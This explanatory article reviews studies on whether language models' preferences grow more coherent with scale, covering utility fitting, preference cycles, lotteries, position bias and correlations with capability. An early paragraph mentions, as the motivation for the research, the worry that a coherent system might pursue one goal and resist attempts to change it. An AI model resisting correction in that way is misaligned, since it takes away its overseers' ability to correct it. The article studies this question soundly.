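# Do Language Models' Preferences Grow More Coherent with Scale?

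## What does it mean for a language model to have coherent preferences?

A language model is a computer program that reads text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini use language models to write replies one token at a time, picking each token according to these probabilities and adding it to the text. Researchers can ask a model which of two outcomes it would prefer, repeat this for thousands of pairs, and check whether the answers are consistent. The model's preferences are coherent if they are complete and transitive, which together mean that a single ranking of the outcomes, from worst to best, accounts for every answer.

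Researchers disagree about whether preferences become more coherent as models grow. People who study AI risk care about the answer because a system with a single consistent preference ranking might also pursue a single goal and resist attempts to change that goal. A system whose preferences shift with the wording of a question seems less likely to do so, although having a consistent ranking is not the same as having a goal.

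Developers train a model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in an enormous body of text. In post-training, developers adjust it with sample conversations, ratings of its replies and tasks whose answers they can check, until it responds as a helpful assistant. For most of its experiments, *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) lists only chat models, which have been through both stages. Any coherence in their answers could therefore come from either stage.

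"Growth" is also ambiguous, because it can refer to scale or capability. Scale means a model's size, measured in parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) or in the computation used to train it. Capability means how well the model does on tests such as MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across 57 subjects. The two usually rise together, but a newer small model with better training data can outscore an older one several times its size. Mazeika and colleagues write of "scale" but plot their results against MMLU scores, so strictly speaking, their graphs show a relation with capability.

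Reasoning time, or how much reasoning a model writes out before it answers, varies separately from both. The same model often does better on hard problems when it has more reasoning time, yet many preference experiments allow none and require a one-letter reply. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, ask for financial choices this way and liken the replies to fast, associative thinking. Their results don't show what the same models would choose after a page of deliberation.

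Capability does not guarantee coherent preferences. Buchanan and Foster point out that ability helps a model find the correct answer to a factual question, but a trade-off between risk and return has no correct answer. A model can reason well and still have no stable preference about how to balance the two. Ability might help indirectly, since a model that misreads the options will answer erratically, but only experiments can show how much.

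### Completeness, transitivity and utility

*Models in Microeconomic Theory* (Osborne and Rubinstein, 2023) describes preferences as the answers to a questionnaire. For every pair of alternatives x and y, a person ticks one of three boxes to say that she prefers x, prefers y, or finds them equally desirable. Completeness means that one of the boxes fits for every pair. It allows for indifference but not for having no view, as when someone is unable to say whether she would rather see the pyramids of Giza destroyed or the giant panda extinct.

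A person's preferences are transitive if, whenever she prefers A to B and B to C, she also prefers A to C. If she instead prefers C to A, her preferences form a cycle. The classic argument against cycles is the money pump, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) explains with the example of a stamp collector. She prefers stamp A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay 10 cents to swap a stamp for one she prefers. She starts with A and pays to exchange it for C, then C for B, then B for A. She now has her original stamp but is 30 cents poorer, and the dealer can start again. The argument assumes that she will keep paying for each swap whatever has happened before, but a collector who noticed the pattern might stop.

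A person's preferences can form a cycle even when each criterion behind them is coherent. Osborne and Rubinstein describe a person who has three criteria and, between any two options, prefers the one that most of the criteria rank higher. One criterion ranks the options a, b, c; another ranks them b, c, a; the last ranks them c, a, b. Two of the three criteria put a above b, two put b above c, and two put c above a, so the person's preferences form a cycle. The same can happen to any chooser with several motives, because combining several consistent rankings may not produce a consistent one.

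When preferences over a finite set of outcomes are complete and transitive, a utility function can always represent them. This function assigns each outcome a number, with preferred outcomes getting higher numbers. We can prove that it exists by building it. We assign 1 to the outcomes that are no better than any other, remove them, assign 2 to the lowest-ranked outcomes that remain, and continue until none are left. Suppose a model prefers $500,000 to a kayak, is indifferent between a kayak and a horse, and prefers all of these to an asteroid strike. The asteroid strike gets 1, the kayak and the horse get 2, and the money gets 3.

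Completeness ensures that every comparison the recipe needs has an answer. Transitivity ensures that there is always a lowest outcome to remove, because moving repeatedly to a worse outcome can never lead back to an earlier one. If the preferences form a cycle, no recipe can work, because A's number would have to exceed B's, B's would have to exceed C's, and C's would have to exceed A's. The theorem shows only that suitable numbers exist. As Osborne and Rubinstein note, it does not imply that the chooser uses them.

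The numbers 1, 2 and 3 are also largely arbitrary. Any others in the same order, say −17, 5 and 900, represent the same preferences. Economists call this kind of utility function ordinal. It doesn't show whether the step from asteroid to kayak is larger than the step from kayak to $500,000. A cardinal utility function does, but constructing one requires more evidence, usually choices between lotteries. For example, someone might be indifferent between a kayak for certain and a coin toss between a horse and a bicycle. If she values a lottery at the average utility of its prizes, weighted by their probabilities, then the kayak's utility is halfway between the other two. Economists call this condition the expected utility property. Someone can rank outcomes consistently without valuing lotteries this way.

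Evidence about preferences comes in two forms. A stated preference is what someone claims to prefer when asked about descriptions of outcomes, while a revealed preference is what they choose when the choice has to be carried out. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preference by choice alone, without reference to mental states, but most economists have not gone that far. Studies of language models use the terms loosely. Mazeika and colleagues describe their main method as stated preference, but in an appendix they call answers to the same kind of question "revealed preferences". Buchanan and Foster call a one-token answer about a hypothetical portfolio a revealed preference, although the choice has no consequences for the model.

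### From answers to utilities

The standard experiment starts with a list of outcomes. Mazeika and colleagues wrote 500, ranging from "You receive a kayak" to a rise in US interest rates. They show the model two at a time, labelled A and B, ask which state of the world it would prefer, and tell it to reply with only the letter. This forced choice leaves no room for a tie or a refusal, so the answers look complete whether or not the model has a preference, and researchers need some other sign of completeness. Mazeika and colleagues use the average confidence of the choices, meaning how decisively and consistently a model favours one outcome across variations of the same comparison. Buchanan and Foster use the probability that the model replies with one of the permitted letters. Both measures are called completeness, but a model could do well on one and badly on the other.

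A model can answer the same question differently each time, because the program draws each token at random from the model's probabilities. Mazeika and colleagues therefore ask most questions ten times with the two outcomes in one order and ten times with the order swapped. If the model picks one outcome in 14 of the 20 answers, that outcome's choice probability against the other is 0.7. Swapping the order also corrects for position bias, the tendency to pick an option because of where it appears in the question. A model that always replies "A" picks each outcome ten times, so the result is a 50–50 split, the same as for a model that is indifferent.

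Five hundred outcomes make 124,750 pairs, and collecting 20 answers for each would take about 2.5 million answers. To reduce that number, the researchers first query a random selection of pairs and roughly estimate the utilities. They then focus on pairs whose outcomes have similar estimated utilities and few comparisons so far.

Turning choice probabilities into utilities requires a random utility model, which treats the value of each outcome as a number that varies from one occasion to the next. The idea goes back to 1927, when the psychologist Louis Thurstone described a way to measure qualities that have no physical unit, such as the excellence of handwriting, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*. He noticed that an observer who repeatedly compares the same two specimens does not always prefer the same one, and he used this inconsistency to measure the distance between them. The more consistently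 the observer prefers one specimen, the farther apart the two are on the observer's scale.

In the version that Mazeika and colleagues use, the utility of each outcome follows a bell curve with a mean μ and a variance σ². On each occasion the model in effect draws one value for x and one for y, independently, and picks the higher. The probability that it picks x is

P(x over y) = Φ((μx − μy)/√(σx² + σy²)),

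where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard bell curve, with mean 0 and variance 1, yields a value below z. Suppose the means lie one unit apart and both variances are 1. The fraction is 1/√2, or about 0.71, and Φ(0.71) is about 0.76. The model should pick x in roughly three rounds out of four. If the variance of y were 8 instead, the fraction would fall to 1/3 and the probability to 0.63, although the means had not moved. A computer program runs the calculation backwards and finds the means and variances that best match the observed choices.

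The main alternative is the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each outcome a single score s and sets the probability of choosing x over y at 1/(1 + e^−(sx − sy)). If x scores one unit higher than y, that probability is 0.73. The curve has nearly the same shape as Thurstone's once the units are adjusted. But because each outcome has no variance of its own, the Bradley–Terry model cannot represent a language model that is steady about one outcome and erratic about another.

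The gaps between fitted utilities measure how reliably a model chooses one option over another. A model that always takes $11 over $10 will get a wide gap between the two, but this doesn't show that the extra dollar matters enormously to it. The gaps make the utilities look cardinal, but whether they also behave as cardinal utilities in choices between lotteries needs a separate test.

Buchanan and Foster point out that when a language model must choose between two permitted letters, its choice probabilities have exactly the Bradley–Terry form. This is because the model gives each possible token a score, called a logit, and a fixed formula converts the scores into probabilities. The scores are specific to one prompt, however, so this form does not by itself give the model a utility function. Nothing in the model's design makes the score behind "horse" in a question about horses and kayaks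 agree with the score behind "horse" in a question about horses and money. Coherence requires this agreement across questions, and experiments are needed to find out whether a model has it.

Random utility models also assume transitivity. In Thurstone's formula, x beats y more than half the time exactly when x has the higher mean, and the means cannot form a cycle because they are numbers. The program will therefore return a ranking even if the answers it is given are full of cycles. Singh and Davidov (2026), who design statistical tests for cycles in paired comparisons, write that users of such models rarely verify the transitivity assumption, that violations are common, and that these violations can substantially distort the resulting rankings.

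Being able to fit utilities to a model's choices is therefore no evidence that its preferences are coherent, so researchers have to measure how well the utilities fit. They usually fit the utilities to some of the pairs and test whether those utilities predict the model's choices on the rest. Mazeika and colleagues reduce each choice probability to a win or a loss and report the share of wins that the utilities predict correctly, where guessing would score about 50%. The score depends partly on which pairs are tested, since a choice between an asteroid strike and a free kayak is easy to predict, while one between a kayak and a horse may not be.

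### How often chance produces a cycle

The other common measure counts cycles directly, and the count has to be compared with what random choice would produce. If a model answered every question by tossing a coin, each of the three pairs among three outcomes could go two ways, giving eight equally likely patterns. Six of these are rankings, and two are cycles (A over B, B over C and C over A, or the reverse). Random choice therefore produces cycles in 25% of triples, so a model with cycles in 20% of triples is only slightly more coherent than random choice by this measure.

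The same cycle rate can result from general disorder or from one stray answer that touches many triples. R Documentation's *Circular Triads (Intransitive Cycles)*, a manual page for statistical software, reproduces a dog's choices between six foods, which the statisticians Maurice Kendall and Bernard Babington Smith published in 1940. Six foods make 20 triples, and 5 of the dog's are cycles, the average if each choice were a coin toss. But four of the five include one odd choice, apple over meat. The dog chose meat over the other four foods, and all four over apple. Reversing the choice of apple over meat would leave only one cycle.

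People produce cycles too. Osborne and Rubinstein report on about 1,300 responses to a questionnaire that asked people to compare nine holiday packages in pairs. Only 15% of the responses contained no violation of transitivity, and the median respondent had 6 violations among 84 triples. The 25% baseline does not apply here, because respondents could call two packages equally desirable. One common source of violations was a package that appeared twice with its features listed in a different order. Almost everyone rated the two versions equal, but many then ranked them differently against a third package.

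*On the likelihood of cyclic comparisons* (Rubinstein and Segal, 2012) gives the general formula for the probability that independent forced choices among three options form a cycle. Let p be the probability of choosing A over B, q that of B over C, and r that of C over A. The probability of a cycle is pqr + (1 − p)(1 − q)(1 − r), which is 1/4 when all three are one half. For example, if a chooser fits Thurstone's model with means of 2, 1 and 0 for A, B and C and every variance equal to 1, then p and q are 0.76, r is about 0.08, and the probability of a cycle is roughly 10%. Noise alone produces these cycles, because the chooser has one fixed underlying ranking. Nearly all of them disappear if researchers repeat each question many times and count only the majority answer, so cycle rates are hard to compare between studies that handle repetition differently.

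A low rate of cycles can also mislead, because a chooser with no overall ranking may produce few of them. Rubinstein and Segal construct three options whose values fluctuate as in Thurstone's model, but take discrete values instead of following bell curves. Option A is worth 4 with probability 1/3 and otherwise 1. Option B is worth 3 with probability 2/3 and otherwise 0. Option C is always worth 2. A beats B five times in nine, B beats C two times in three, and C beats A two times in three, so there is no overall ranking. Yet a single round of questions produces a cycle only 8 times in 27, or about 30%, and they prove that no other choice of values can produce a higher rate under this procedure. They conclude that a small number of cycles does not show that a chooser has fixed, transitive preferences and makes occasional mistakes. With these three options, repeating the questions makes the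 cycle clearer, because the majority answers themselves form a cycle.

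## Which studies find that coherence rises with scale?

Researchers began testing language models for economic rationality in 2023, when Yiting Chen and colleagues published *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*. In 2024, Narun Raman and colleagues introduced a benchmark called STEER, and Jillian Ross and colleagues ran further tests. Mazeika and colleagues accept that models can act rationally in small, structured tasks like these, but object that a handful of budget decisions covers a very narrow range of choices. A model could divide a budget sensibly between two goods and still have no consistent view on whether a free horse is better than a fall in global poverty.

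Their own study, *Utility Engineering*, first appeared in February 2025 and uses a much more varied set of 500 outcomes, including becoming a fry cook at McDonald's, spending six hours helping an author edit a novel, and Japan granting citizenship to a selection of AIs. The question presents both options as observations about the world, so the researchers can compare a gift with a news event by treating each as a fact the model has just learned. The question doesn't specify what else is true of the world. As Mazeika and colleagues point out, a model that already believes there is a cure for cancer may put little value on learning of one.

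They report results for 18 open-weight models, which anyone can download, and 5 proprietary ones. An appendix lists 28 open-weight models, so the number behind each graph may vary. The smallest model is Alibaba's Qwen2.5 0.5B, with half a billion parameters, and the largest open one is Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, about 800 times bigger. The proprietary models include OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both from 2024. Their makers don't publish parameter counts, so graphs that include them use MMLU scores as the horizontal axis instead.

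For each model, the researchers start with 500 random pairs, add pairs with similar estimated utilities, and stop at 8,965, about 7% of all possible pairs. This is enough to estimate a mean and a variance for each outcome. They test the fitted utilities on separate, randomly chosen pairs. Many of the pairs used for fitting are therefore close choices, while many of the test pairs are lopsided and easier to predict.

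### Fewer cycles and better-fitting utilities

More capable models' choices were more decisive, formed fewer cycles and fitted a utility function better. The table below gives the correlation of each measure with MMLU scores and the results of several further tests. A correlation of 1 or −1 means that the models lie exactly on a straight line, and 0 means no linear relation. Mazeika and colleagues revised some of the graphs between the first version and the final one, which they presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2025. Three correlations became weaker and one became stronger.

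| Measure | Correlation with MMLU, final version | First version |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence of choices | 0.87 | 0.80 |
| Probability of a cycle (logarithm) | −0.79 | −0.79 |
| Accuracy of fitted utilities | 0.76 | −0.77 (for an error measure instead) |
| Error in valuing explicit lotteries | −0.87 | −0.91 |
| Error in valuing implicit lotteries | −0.68 | −0.77 |
| Error in valuing means to an end | −0.56 | −0.66 |
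| Disagreement among models of similar capability | −0.98 | −0.98 |

For comparison, Mazeika and colleagues ran the same procedure on a program that picks A or B at random. Its average confidence was 58.7% rather than 50% because twenty random picks rarely split evenly. The utilities fitted to its answers predicted 50.3% of the held-out choices. GPT-4o had an average confidence of 90.3%, and its utilities predicted 92.0% of the held-out choices, after the usual averaging over both option orders.

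The figures for cycles are harder to interpret. The researchers write that the largest models produce cycles less than 1% of the time. But the logarithm they give for GPT-4o's rate is −1.61, or about 2.5%, even though GPT-4o has the highest MMLU score of the 21 models they sort by that measure. The random program's logarithm is −0.484, or about 33%, although coin tosses should produce cycles in only 25% of triples. This suggests that they don't count cycles in the standard way. The ratio between the two rates is probably more reliable than either rate alone. GPT-4o produced cycles about one-thirteenth as often as the random program.

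Confidence, cycles and accuracy are not independent evidence, because all three depend on how randomly a model answers. Suppose every model has a fixed ranking of the outcomes, and larger models just answer less randomly. Their confidence would rise, cycles would become rarer, and the fitted utilities would predict more of their choices, even though no model's ranking had become more orderly. This could explain some of the trend.

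However, less random variation can't fully explain a good fit, because a model could choose in cycles with complete confidence. Mazeika and colleagues note that rising confidence doesn't show whether preferences are coherent or arranged at random. GPT-4o's accuracy of 92% rules out a random arrangement. Confidence is also a doubtful measure of completeness, because a model with complete preferences can still be indifferent between two options.

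### Lotteries, means and delays

Mazeika and colleagues also tested whether the fitted utilities predict how a model values lotteries. They added lotteries, such as a 50% chance of $100 and a 50% chance of $0, to the list of options and estimated each lottery's utility from the model's choices. They compared this estimate with the probability-weighted average of the prizes' utilities. Suppose $100 has a utility of 0.4 and $0 has a utility of −0.8. The lottery should then have a utility of −0.2, so if the estimate from the model's choices is 0.1, the error is 0.3.

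The average error falls from roughly 1 to roughly 0.3 as MMLU scores rise. The utilities span about −3 to 3, so the best models come fairly close to satisfying the expected utility property. Part of the improvement may again come from less random variation, because noisy choices make both sides of the comparison less accurate.

A model might do well on explicit lotteries by multiplying the numbers in the question, so Mazeika and colleagues also used implicit lotteries, which give no probabilities. One example is a Democrat winning the US presidency in 2028, without specifying which Democrat. The utility of this outcome should equal the average utility of the possible Democratic winners, weighted by each one's chances. The error again falls with capability, though the correlation is weaker, and the researchers infer that models weigh up the underlying events. A simpler explanation for this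 example is that a model generally favours Democrats. It would then rate the party's victory about as highly as each candidate's, and so match the average without weighing probabilities.

Another experiment tested whether models value some situations as means to an end. The researchers wrote 20 short scenarios, each with two starting situations and two results. In one, Bob either works hard for a promotion or doesn't, and ends up either promoted with a higher salary or burnt out and leaving the company. Hard work gives him a 70% chance of the promotion, compared with 20% otherwise. If the promotion is worth 1 and burnout 0, working hard should be worth 0.7 and not working hard 0.2. For each scenario, the researchers looked for values of the two results that made the model's utilities for the two situations and two results fit this pattern as closely as possible, then measured the remaining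 error.

This error also falls with capability, but the correlation of −0.56 is the weakest in the table. As a check, the researchers replaced the probabilities with unrealistic ones, so that hard work made a promotion less likely. The error then had almost no correlation with MMLU scores (0.13). The researchers describe the errors under unrealistic probabilities as much higher, but the two graphs cover similar ranges, about 0.1 to 0.6 and 0.15 to 0.5. The difference must therefore be mainly among the more capable models.

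The check shows that the utilities of capable models fit realistic probabilities better than reversed ones, but it doesn't show why. A model that had learned from its training text that people praise both hard work and promotions would rate both highly, and its utilities would show the same pattern even if it didn't value hard work for what it leads to.

The researchers also offered models a choice between $1,000 now and a different sum after a delay of 1 to 60 months. For each delay, they estimated the later sum that a model treated as equal to $1,000 now. They compared two formulas for how value declines with time. Exponential discounting reduces the value by the same percentage each month, while hyperbolic discounting reduces it by a percentage that starts large and then shrinks. GPT-4o's choices closely followed a hyperbolic curve. Across models, the hyperbolic formula fitted better as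 MMLU scores rose (a correlation of −0.58 between score and error), while the fit of the exponential formula barely changed (0.09). The main analysis excluded models whose answers gave no consistent curve.

Hyperbolic discounting is orderly, but it can lead to inconsistent choices over time. Suppose a chooser divides any sum by 1 plus a tenth of the delay in months. She prefers $1,000 now to $1,500 in ten months, because the later sum is worth only $750 to her today. If both delays are 30 months longer, the sums are worth $250 and $300 to her, so she prefers the larger one. But if she can choose again after those 30 months, she will switch to the $1,000. An exponential discounter never reverses like this. Mazeika and colleagues did not test for such reversals, but their result implies that a model can become more coherent by one standard while following a pattern that economists regard as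 inconsistent by another.

### Changes to the surface of the question

If a model's ranking depended on incidental features of the question, a good fit would mean little. Mazeika and colleagues therefore estimated the utilities again after changing the question in five ways:

- They translated it into Arabic, Chinese, French, Korean, Russian and Spanish, which with English makes seven languages.
- They altered capitalisation, punctuation and spacing, and introduced typing errors.
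- They rephrased it, for example by asking which of the choices the model would select.
- They replaced the labels A and B with others, such as Red and Blue, 1 and 2, or Alpha and Beta.
- They placed it after a long record of software work, with a bug report, some code and the model's own attempted fix.

For each kind of change, they calculated the correlation between the utilities from every pair of versions. They report high correlations throughout, far above those for randomly generated utilities. In the software test, they also tracked the utilities of seven outcomes as the model saw more of the record. GPT-4o-mini's utilities hardly changed, with trend-line slopes between −0.06 and 0.07.

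These checks cover only GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini. They are evidence that these models' rankings are stable under superficial changes, but they can't show whether this stability increases with scale, because the study has no matching results for weak models.

If the utilities follow a bell curve, two versions that correlate at 0.95 will still disagree about which outcome is better in roughly one pair out of ten. Most of these will be pairs that the model ranks close together. Such reversals hardly affect a claim that the model prefers a medical breakthrough to an asteroid strike, but they do affect a claim about which of two jobs it would rather do.

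### Tests on newer models

In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) looked for the same trend in choices that models had to carry out. They tested 20 models from 10 providers, from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Many of the models score near the top of MMLU, so the researchers measured capability with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, where scores ranged from 12 to 57.

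In each trial, a model sees two tasks, writes the letter of the one it prefers on the first line, and then starts that task. Wang and colleagues call these choices revealed preferences because the model has to do the task it picks. Having to do the task is the only consequence, but that is more than a model faces when it says it would like an object such as a kayak.

One set of trials uses 200 Quora-style questions in ten categories, such as troubleshooting, relationship advice and ethical judgment. Of these, 180 are real questions from the site, and the researchers designed the other 20 to elicit the sort of text that models produce when they can write about anything. Every model chose one question from each of 900 pairs. Another set uses 720 pairs made from 180 tasks in nine industries. The tasks come from GDPval, OpenAI's collection of professional work tasks. In this set, the researchers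 cut off each reply after 300 tokens to save money, without telling the models in advance.

On the Quora-style questions, cycles became rarer as capability rose, with a correlation of −0.67 (p < 0.01, meaning that chance alone would produce a correlation this strong less than 1% of the time). With 20 models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.3 to −0.9. Preference strength, which measures how far the fitted choice probabilities are from 50–50, rose with capability on both the Quora-style questions (correlation 0.51, p = 0.02) and the work tasks (correlation 0.55).

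Position bias complicates the result for cycles. Wang and colleagues put the two tasks in random order and count cycles without averaging choices over both orders, so a model that always picks the first option will appear to choose at random. Some models come close to this, such as Llama 3.3 70B, which favoured the first option by odds of 257 to 1 on the work tasks. Models that reason before they answer had much weaker position biases on average.

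To test how much this matters, the researchers removed every model that would pick one position at least 76% of the time when the tasks were otherwise equal. On the Quora-style questions, 14 models remained, and the correlation weakened slightly, to −0.60 (p = 0.02). But a second measure, which uses only the models' order on each scale, weakened from −0.65 to −0.43 and was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.13). On the work tasks, 13 models remained, and the correlation was only −0.25 (p = 0.42).

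With 13 models, this weak result is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.7 to 0.35, so it doesn't rule out a trend. The filter also removed five of the eight lowest-scoring models, which left fewer weak models to compare with the strong ones. Still, the result suggests, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge, that weak models with strong position biases may have inflated the trend on work tasks.

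They nevertheless consider the unfiltered figures more representative. They argue that cyclic choices are incoherent whether they come from position bias or from an inconsistent utility function. This is reasonable for someone who delegates decisions to a model, since a choice that depends on the order of a list is a bad choice. It is less convincing as an answer to whether models' valuations become better ordered. A model could have a stable ranking of the tasks and still produce cycles because it tends to pick the first option. Removing that tendency would reduce the cycles without changing what the model values. The filtered figures come closer to measuring this kind of coherence, but for work tasks they don't settle whether it rises with scale.

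A separate experiment found that preferences about the amount of work also sharpen with capability. Models chose between two versions of the same task, one with twice as many items as the other. They picked the shorter version more often for tedious tasks, such as sorting words alphabetically, than for creative ones, such as inventing metaphors. Among the nine models that always reason before answering, this difference correlated with capability at 0.83. Among the nine that don't, the correlation was 0.58, but with so few models it could easily be due to chance (p = 0.10).

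Some tests are too easy to show whether coherence rises with scale. Buchanan and Foster measured the risk attitudes of twelve models with investments that differed only in expected return and standard deviation (a measure of risk), and found that the models' preferences were perfectly or almost perfectly transitive. With scores this close to the maximum, a larger model has little room to do better. The task also makes transitivity easy, because any fixed rule for trading off the two numbers will produce a consistent ranking, whereas there is no such rule for comparing a kayak with a change in interest rates.

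Even in this simple setting, the models were incoherent by some standards. Moving an option within the list could change how much a model valued it. Adding a third investment that was plainly worse than one of the original two could change how strongly the model preferred one of those two to the other. Buchanan and Foster conclude that the order of a model's preferences is fairly stable but their intensity is not, and that the instability affects choices only when the model is close to indifferent. Most of this instability would not show up in a count of cycles.

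### Agreement between models

More capable models also tend to have more similar preferences. Mazeika and colleagues compared the utilities of 21 models in pairs and found that the most capable models were the most similar. They then grouped each model with the four closest to it in MMLU score and measured how much the five disagreed about each outcome. Average disagreement fell as capability rose, with a correlation of −0.98.

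That figure probably overstates how regular the trend is. Neighbouring groups share most of their members, so their averages can't differ much, which smooths the graph. Weak models whose answers were mostly noise would also disagree with one another, even if training had pushed them all towards the same preferences. Part of the apparent convergence may therefore be another effect of falling noise.

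Mazeika and colleagues suggest that models converge because developers pretrain them on overlapping data. Another possible explanation is that developers reward many of the same qualities in an assistant during post-training. Neither would explain coherence by itself, because two models could each have a perfectly consistent ranking and still disagree about everything.

The newer studies found that models share some preferences but not others. Wang and colleagues compared how each pair of models ranked the ten categories of Quora-style questions, and found a median correlation of 0.79. For the nine industries in the work tasks, it was 0.53, and strong models tended to agree with each other, as did weak ones. This is consistent with preferences changing as models improve, but not with weak models simply holding noisier versions of the same preferences. Buchanan and Foster found that every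 model they tested was averse to risk, but how averse varied by the company that made it. Models may agree about which things are good and still make different trade-offs between them.

### What a correlation across models can establish

Each of these trends compares finished models from different makers. A more capable model is usually larger, but it is also likely to be newer, with better training data and more extensive post-training. A correlation with capability can't show which of these differences makes preferences more coherent. When Wang and colleagues replaced their capability index with each model's release date, the correlation with cycles on Quora-style questions was −0.69, about as strong as before. They decline to name any of these variables as the cause. They also had no access to the models as they were before post-training, so they could not tell which preferences came from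 which stage of training.

Another problem for *Utility Engineering* is that it measures capability with MMLU, where models answer with a letter, as they do in the preference questions. A model that struggles to match letters to options would get a low MMLU score and would also appear to have erratic preferences, whatever it knew or valued. But this can't account for the whole trend, because Wang and colleagues found a similar trend with six alternatives to their main index. One was a rating based on people's votes between chatbot replies, which had a correlation of −0.70 with cycles.

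The models are also not independent. Of the 28 open-weight models that Mazeika and colleagues list, 14 belong to Alibaba's Qwen series and 9 to Meta's Llama series. Models in the same series often share training data and methods, so these 28 provide less evidence than 28 models developed separately would. Comparing models within a series could be a better test. For example, the seven Qwen2.5 models belong to the same generation and range from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, so a trend among them would owe less to differences between makers. The correlations in the table instead pool all the series.

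Training can change what a model prefers without changing its size. Mazeika and colleagues further trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 10,000 questions answered by a simulated assembly of US citizens. The model's agreement with the assembly's majority on new questions rose from 73% to 91%. Buchanan and Foster used similar training to give an open model risk attitudes chosen in advance. These experiments don't show that training also makes preferences more coherent, but they make it harder to assume that size is responsible for greater coherence.

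The correlations are more useful for predicting coherence than for showing whether size causes it. If one chat model scores much higher than another, we can expect it to produce fewer cycles on questions like these and to make choices that better fit a single ranking. To test whether size itself has this effect, researchers would need to train models of several sizes on the same data, give them the same post-training, and ask them the same questions before and after post-training.

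## How much of the measured coherence comes from averaging answers?

Mazeika and colleagues pool a model's answers from both option orders before fitting utilities to its choices. If the model picks x with probability P₁ when x comes first and P₂ when x comes second, the pooled probability is (P₁ + P₂)/2. A model that always picks the first option therefore gets a pooled probability of 1/2, so it appears indifferent.

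Suppose a model always picks x when x comes first, and picks it 20% of the time when it comes second. The pooled probability is (1 + 0.2)/2 = 0.6, which looks like a mild preference for x, even though the model mostly picks whichever option comes first. A model that picks x 60% of the time in either order would have the same pooled probability.

The order in which options appear can strongly affect a model's choice. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) examines models' choices between human-written and model-written texts. Across 27 runs, position decided between 8% and 84% of the items, with a median of 40%. When Llama 3.1 70B chose between human-written product descriptions and its own, position decided 72% of the items. The model favoured its own text in 83% of the items where it made the same choice in both orders, but in only 63% of all trials.

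A model can favor the first option even when that option isn't labeled "A". In *When the Judge Acts* (2026), a Qwen model choosing among images still picked the first one in 52% of calls after the researchers replaced the letters with meaningless codes. An even spread would have given 28%. The effect of order can also be small. In *JEV versus LLMs* (2026), reversing the order flipped about 9% of the choices made by a system called JEV, and the scores from the two orders correlated at 0.98.

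Pooling is a sound correction if position works like a fixed bonus. Suppose the log-odds of picking x (the natural logarithm of the odds) are d + b when x comes first and d − b when it comes second, where d is the model's preference for x and b is the bonus for coming first. If d is 1 and b is 3, the model picks x 98% of the time in one order and 12% in the other, so the pooled probability is 55%, compared with 73% if there were no bonus. Pooling makes the preference look weaker, but under this assumption it never reverses its direction. Buchanan and Foster average the log-odds instead of the probabilities, which recovers d exactly.

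This example also shows how position bias can affect a trend with scale. If two models had the same preference, d = 1, but only the weaker model had a position bias, its pooled probability would be 55% and the stronger model's would be 73%. The stronger model would look more decisive only because it lacked the bias. Mazeika and colleagues report that order effects become rarer in larger models, so some of the rise in their confidence measure may come from reduced position bias.

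Any two sets of log-odds, one from each order, can be written as d + b and d − b, so the split can't by itself show that d is a real preference. For d to be a real preference, its values for different pairs must also fit a single ranking.

### Does always picking "A" mean indifference?

After *Utility Engineering* appeared in 2025, critics argued in an online forum that its forced choices might not reflect preferences. A person forced to choose will pick an option even if she objects to both, or to the question, and her answer may have nothing to do with what she would do in real life. They also pointed out that the order of the options sometimes affected the answer more than their content did. One critic reported that GPT-4o-mini usually chose $30 over saving a stranger's life when the money came second, but almost always chose the life when the money came first. The study's first author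 couldn't reproduce this result, and the critic's own repeat runs gave inconsistent probabilities.

The first author replied that order effects are how a model expresses indifference. Someone who doesn't care which option she gets, but has to name one, might say "A" every time. Averaging her answers over both orders would then correctly show that she is indifferent. Mazeika and colleagues later added an appendix in which they call this habit a learned strategy and give three pieces of evidence.

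When GPT-4o chose between $3,000 and a car, it answered "A" whichever option was listed first. At $10,000 it took the money in both orders, and at $1,000 it took the car in both. When neither option wins clearly, a model tends to favour the same letter across different pairs, "A" for GPT-4o and "B" for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Averaging answers over both orders also gave utilities that predicted held-out choices markedly better, across a wide range of models.

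A fixed position bonus could also explain all three results. A model might slightly prefer the car to $3,000, yet answer "A" in both orders because the bonus outweighs that preference. Raising or lowering the sum would make the preference strong enough to overcome the bonus. Pooling would improve the fit by canceling the bonus, whether the model has a weak preference or none. The evidence therefore shows that models with order effects can still have meaningful preferences, but it doesn't show that they answer "A" to signal indifference.

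Buchanan and Foster test this more directly in an appendix. They gave seven open-weight models pairs of investments in both orders and counted how often a model picked the same position both times. This never happened in 1,260 comparisons where one investment had a higher return and a lower risk. It happened 14% of the time when the investment with the higher return was also riskier, and 42% of the time when the two were about equally good according to the model's own estimated utility function.

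This supports the reply's main point that position matters most when the options are close in value. But the 14% rate on ordinary trade-offs means that position also decides some choices between options that aren't tied. Even on the near-ties, the preference that remained after correcting for position averaged 1.8 in log-odds, or odds of about six to one, so many of these pairs were not exact ties for the model.

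The clearest case of indifference is a choice between two identical investments. GPT-4o picked the same label more than 99% of the time, which fits the indifference reply. Llama 3.1 8B split its choices more evenly, at about 58% to 42%. Always giving the same answer when indifferent is therefore common but not universal. For both kinds of model, pooling the answers would correctly show indifference.

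Larger models weren't consistently less affected by position in this experiment. On near-ties, position decided 59% of choices for Llama 3.1 70B and 38% for Llama 3.1 8B. The reverse was true for Qwen 3, where position decided 39% of choices for the 14B model and 53% for the 8B.

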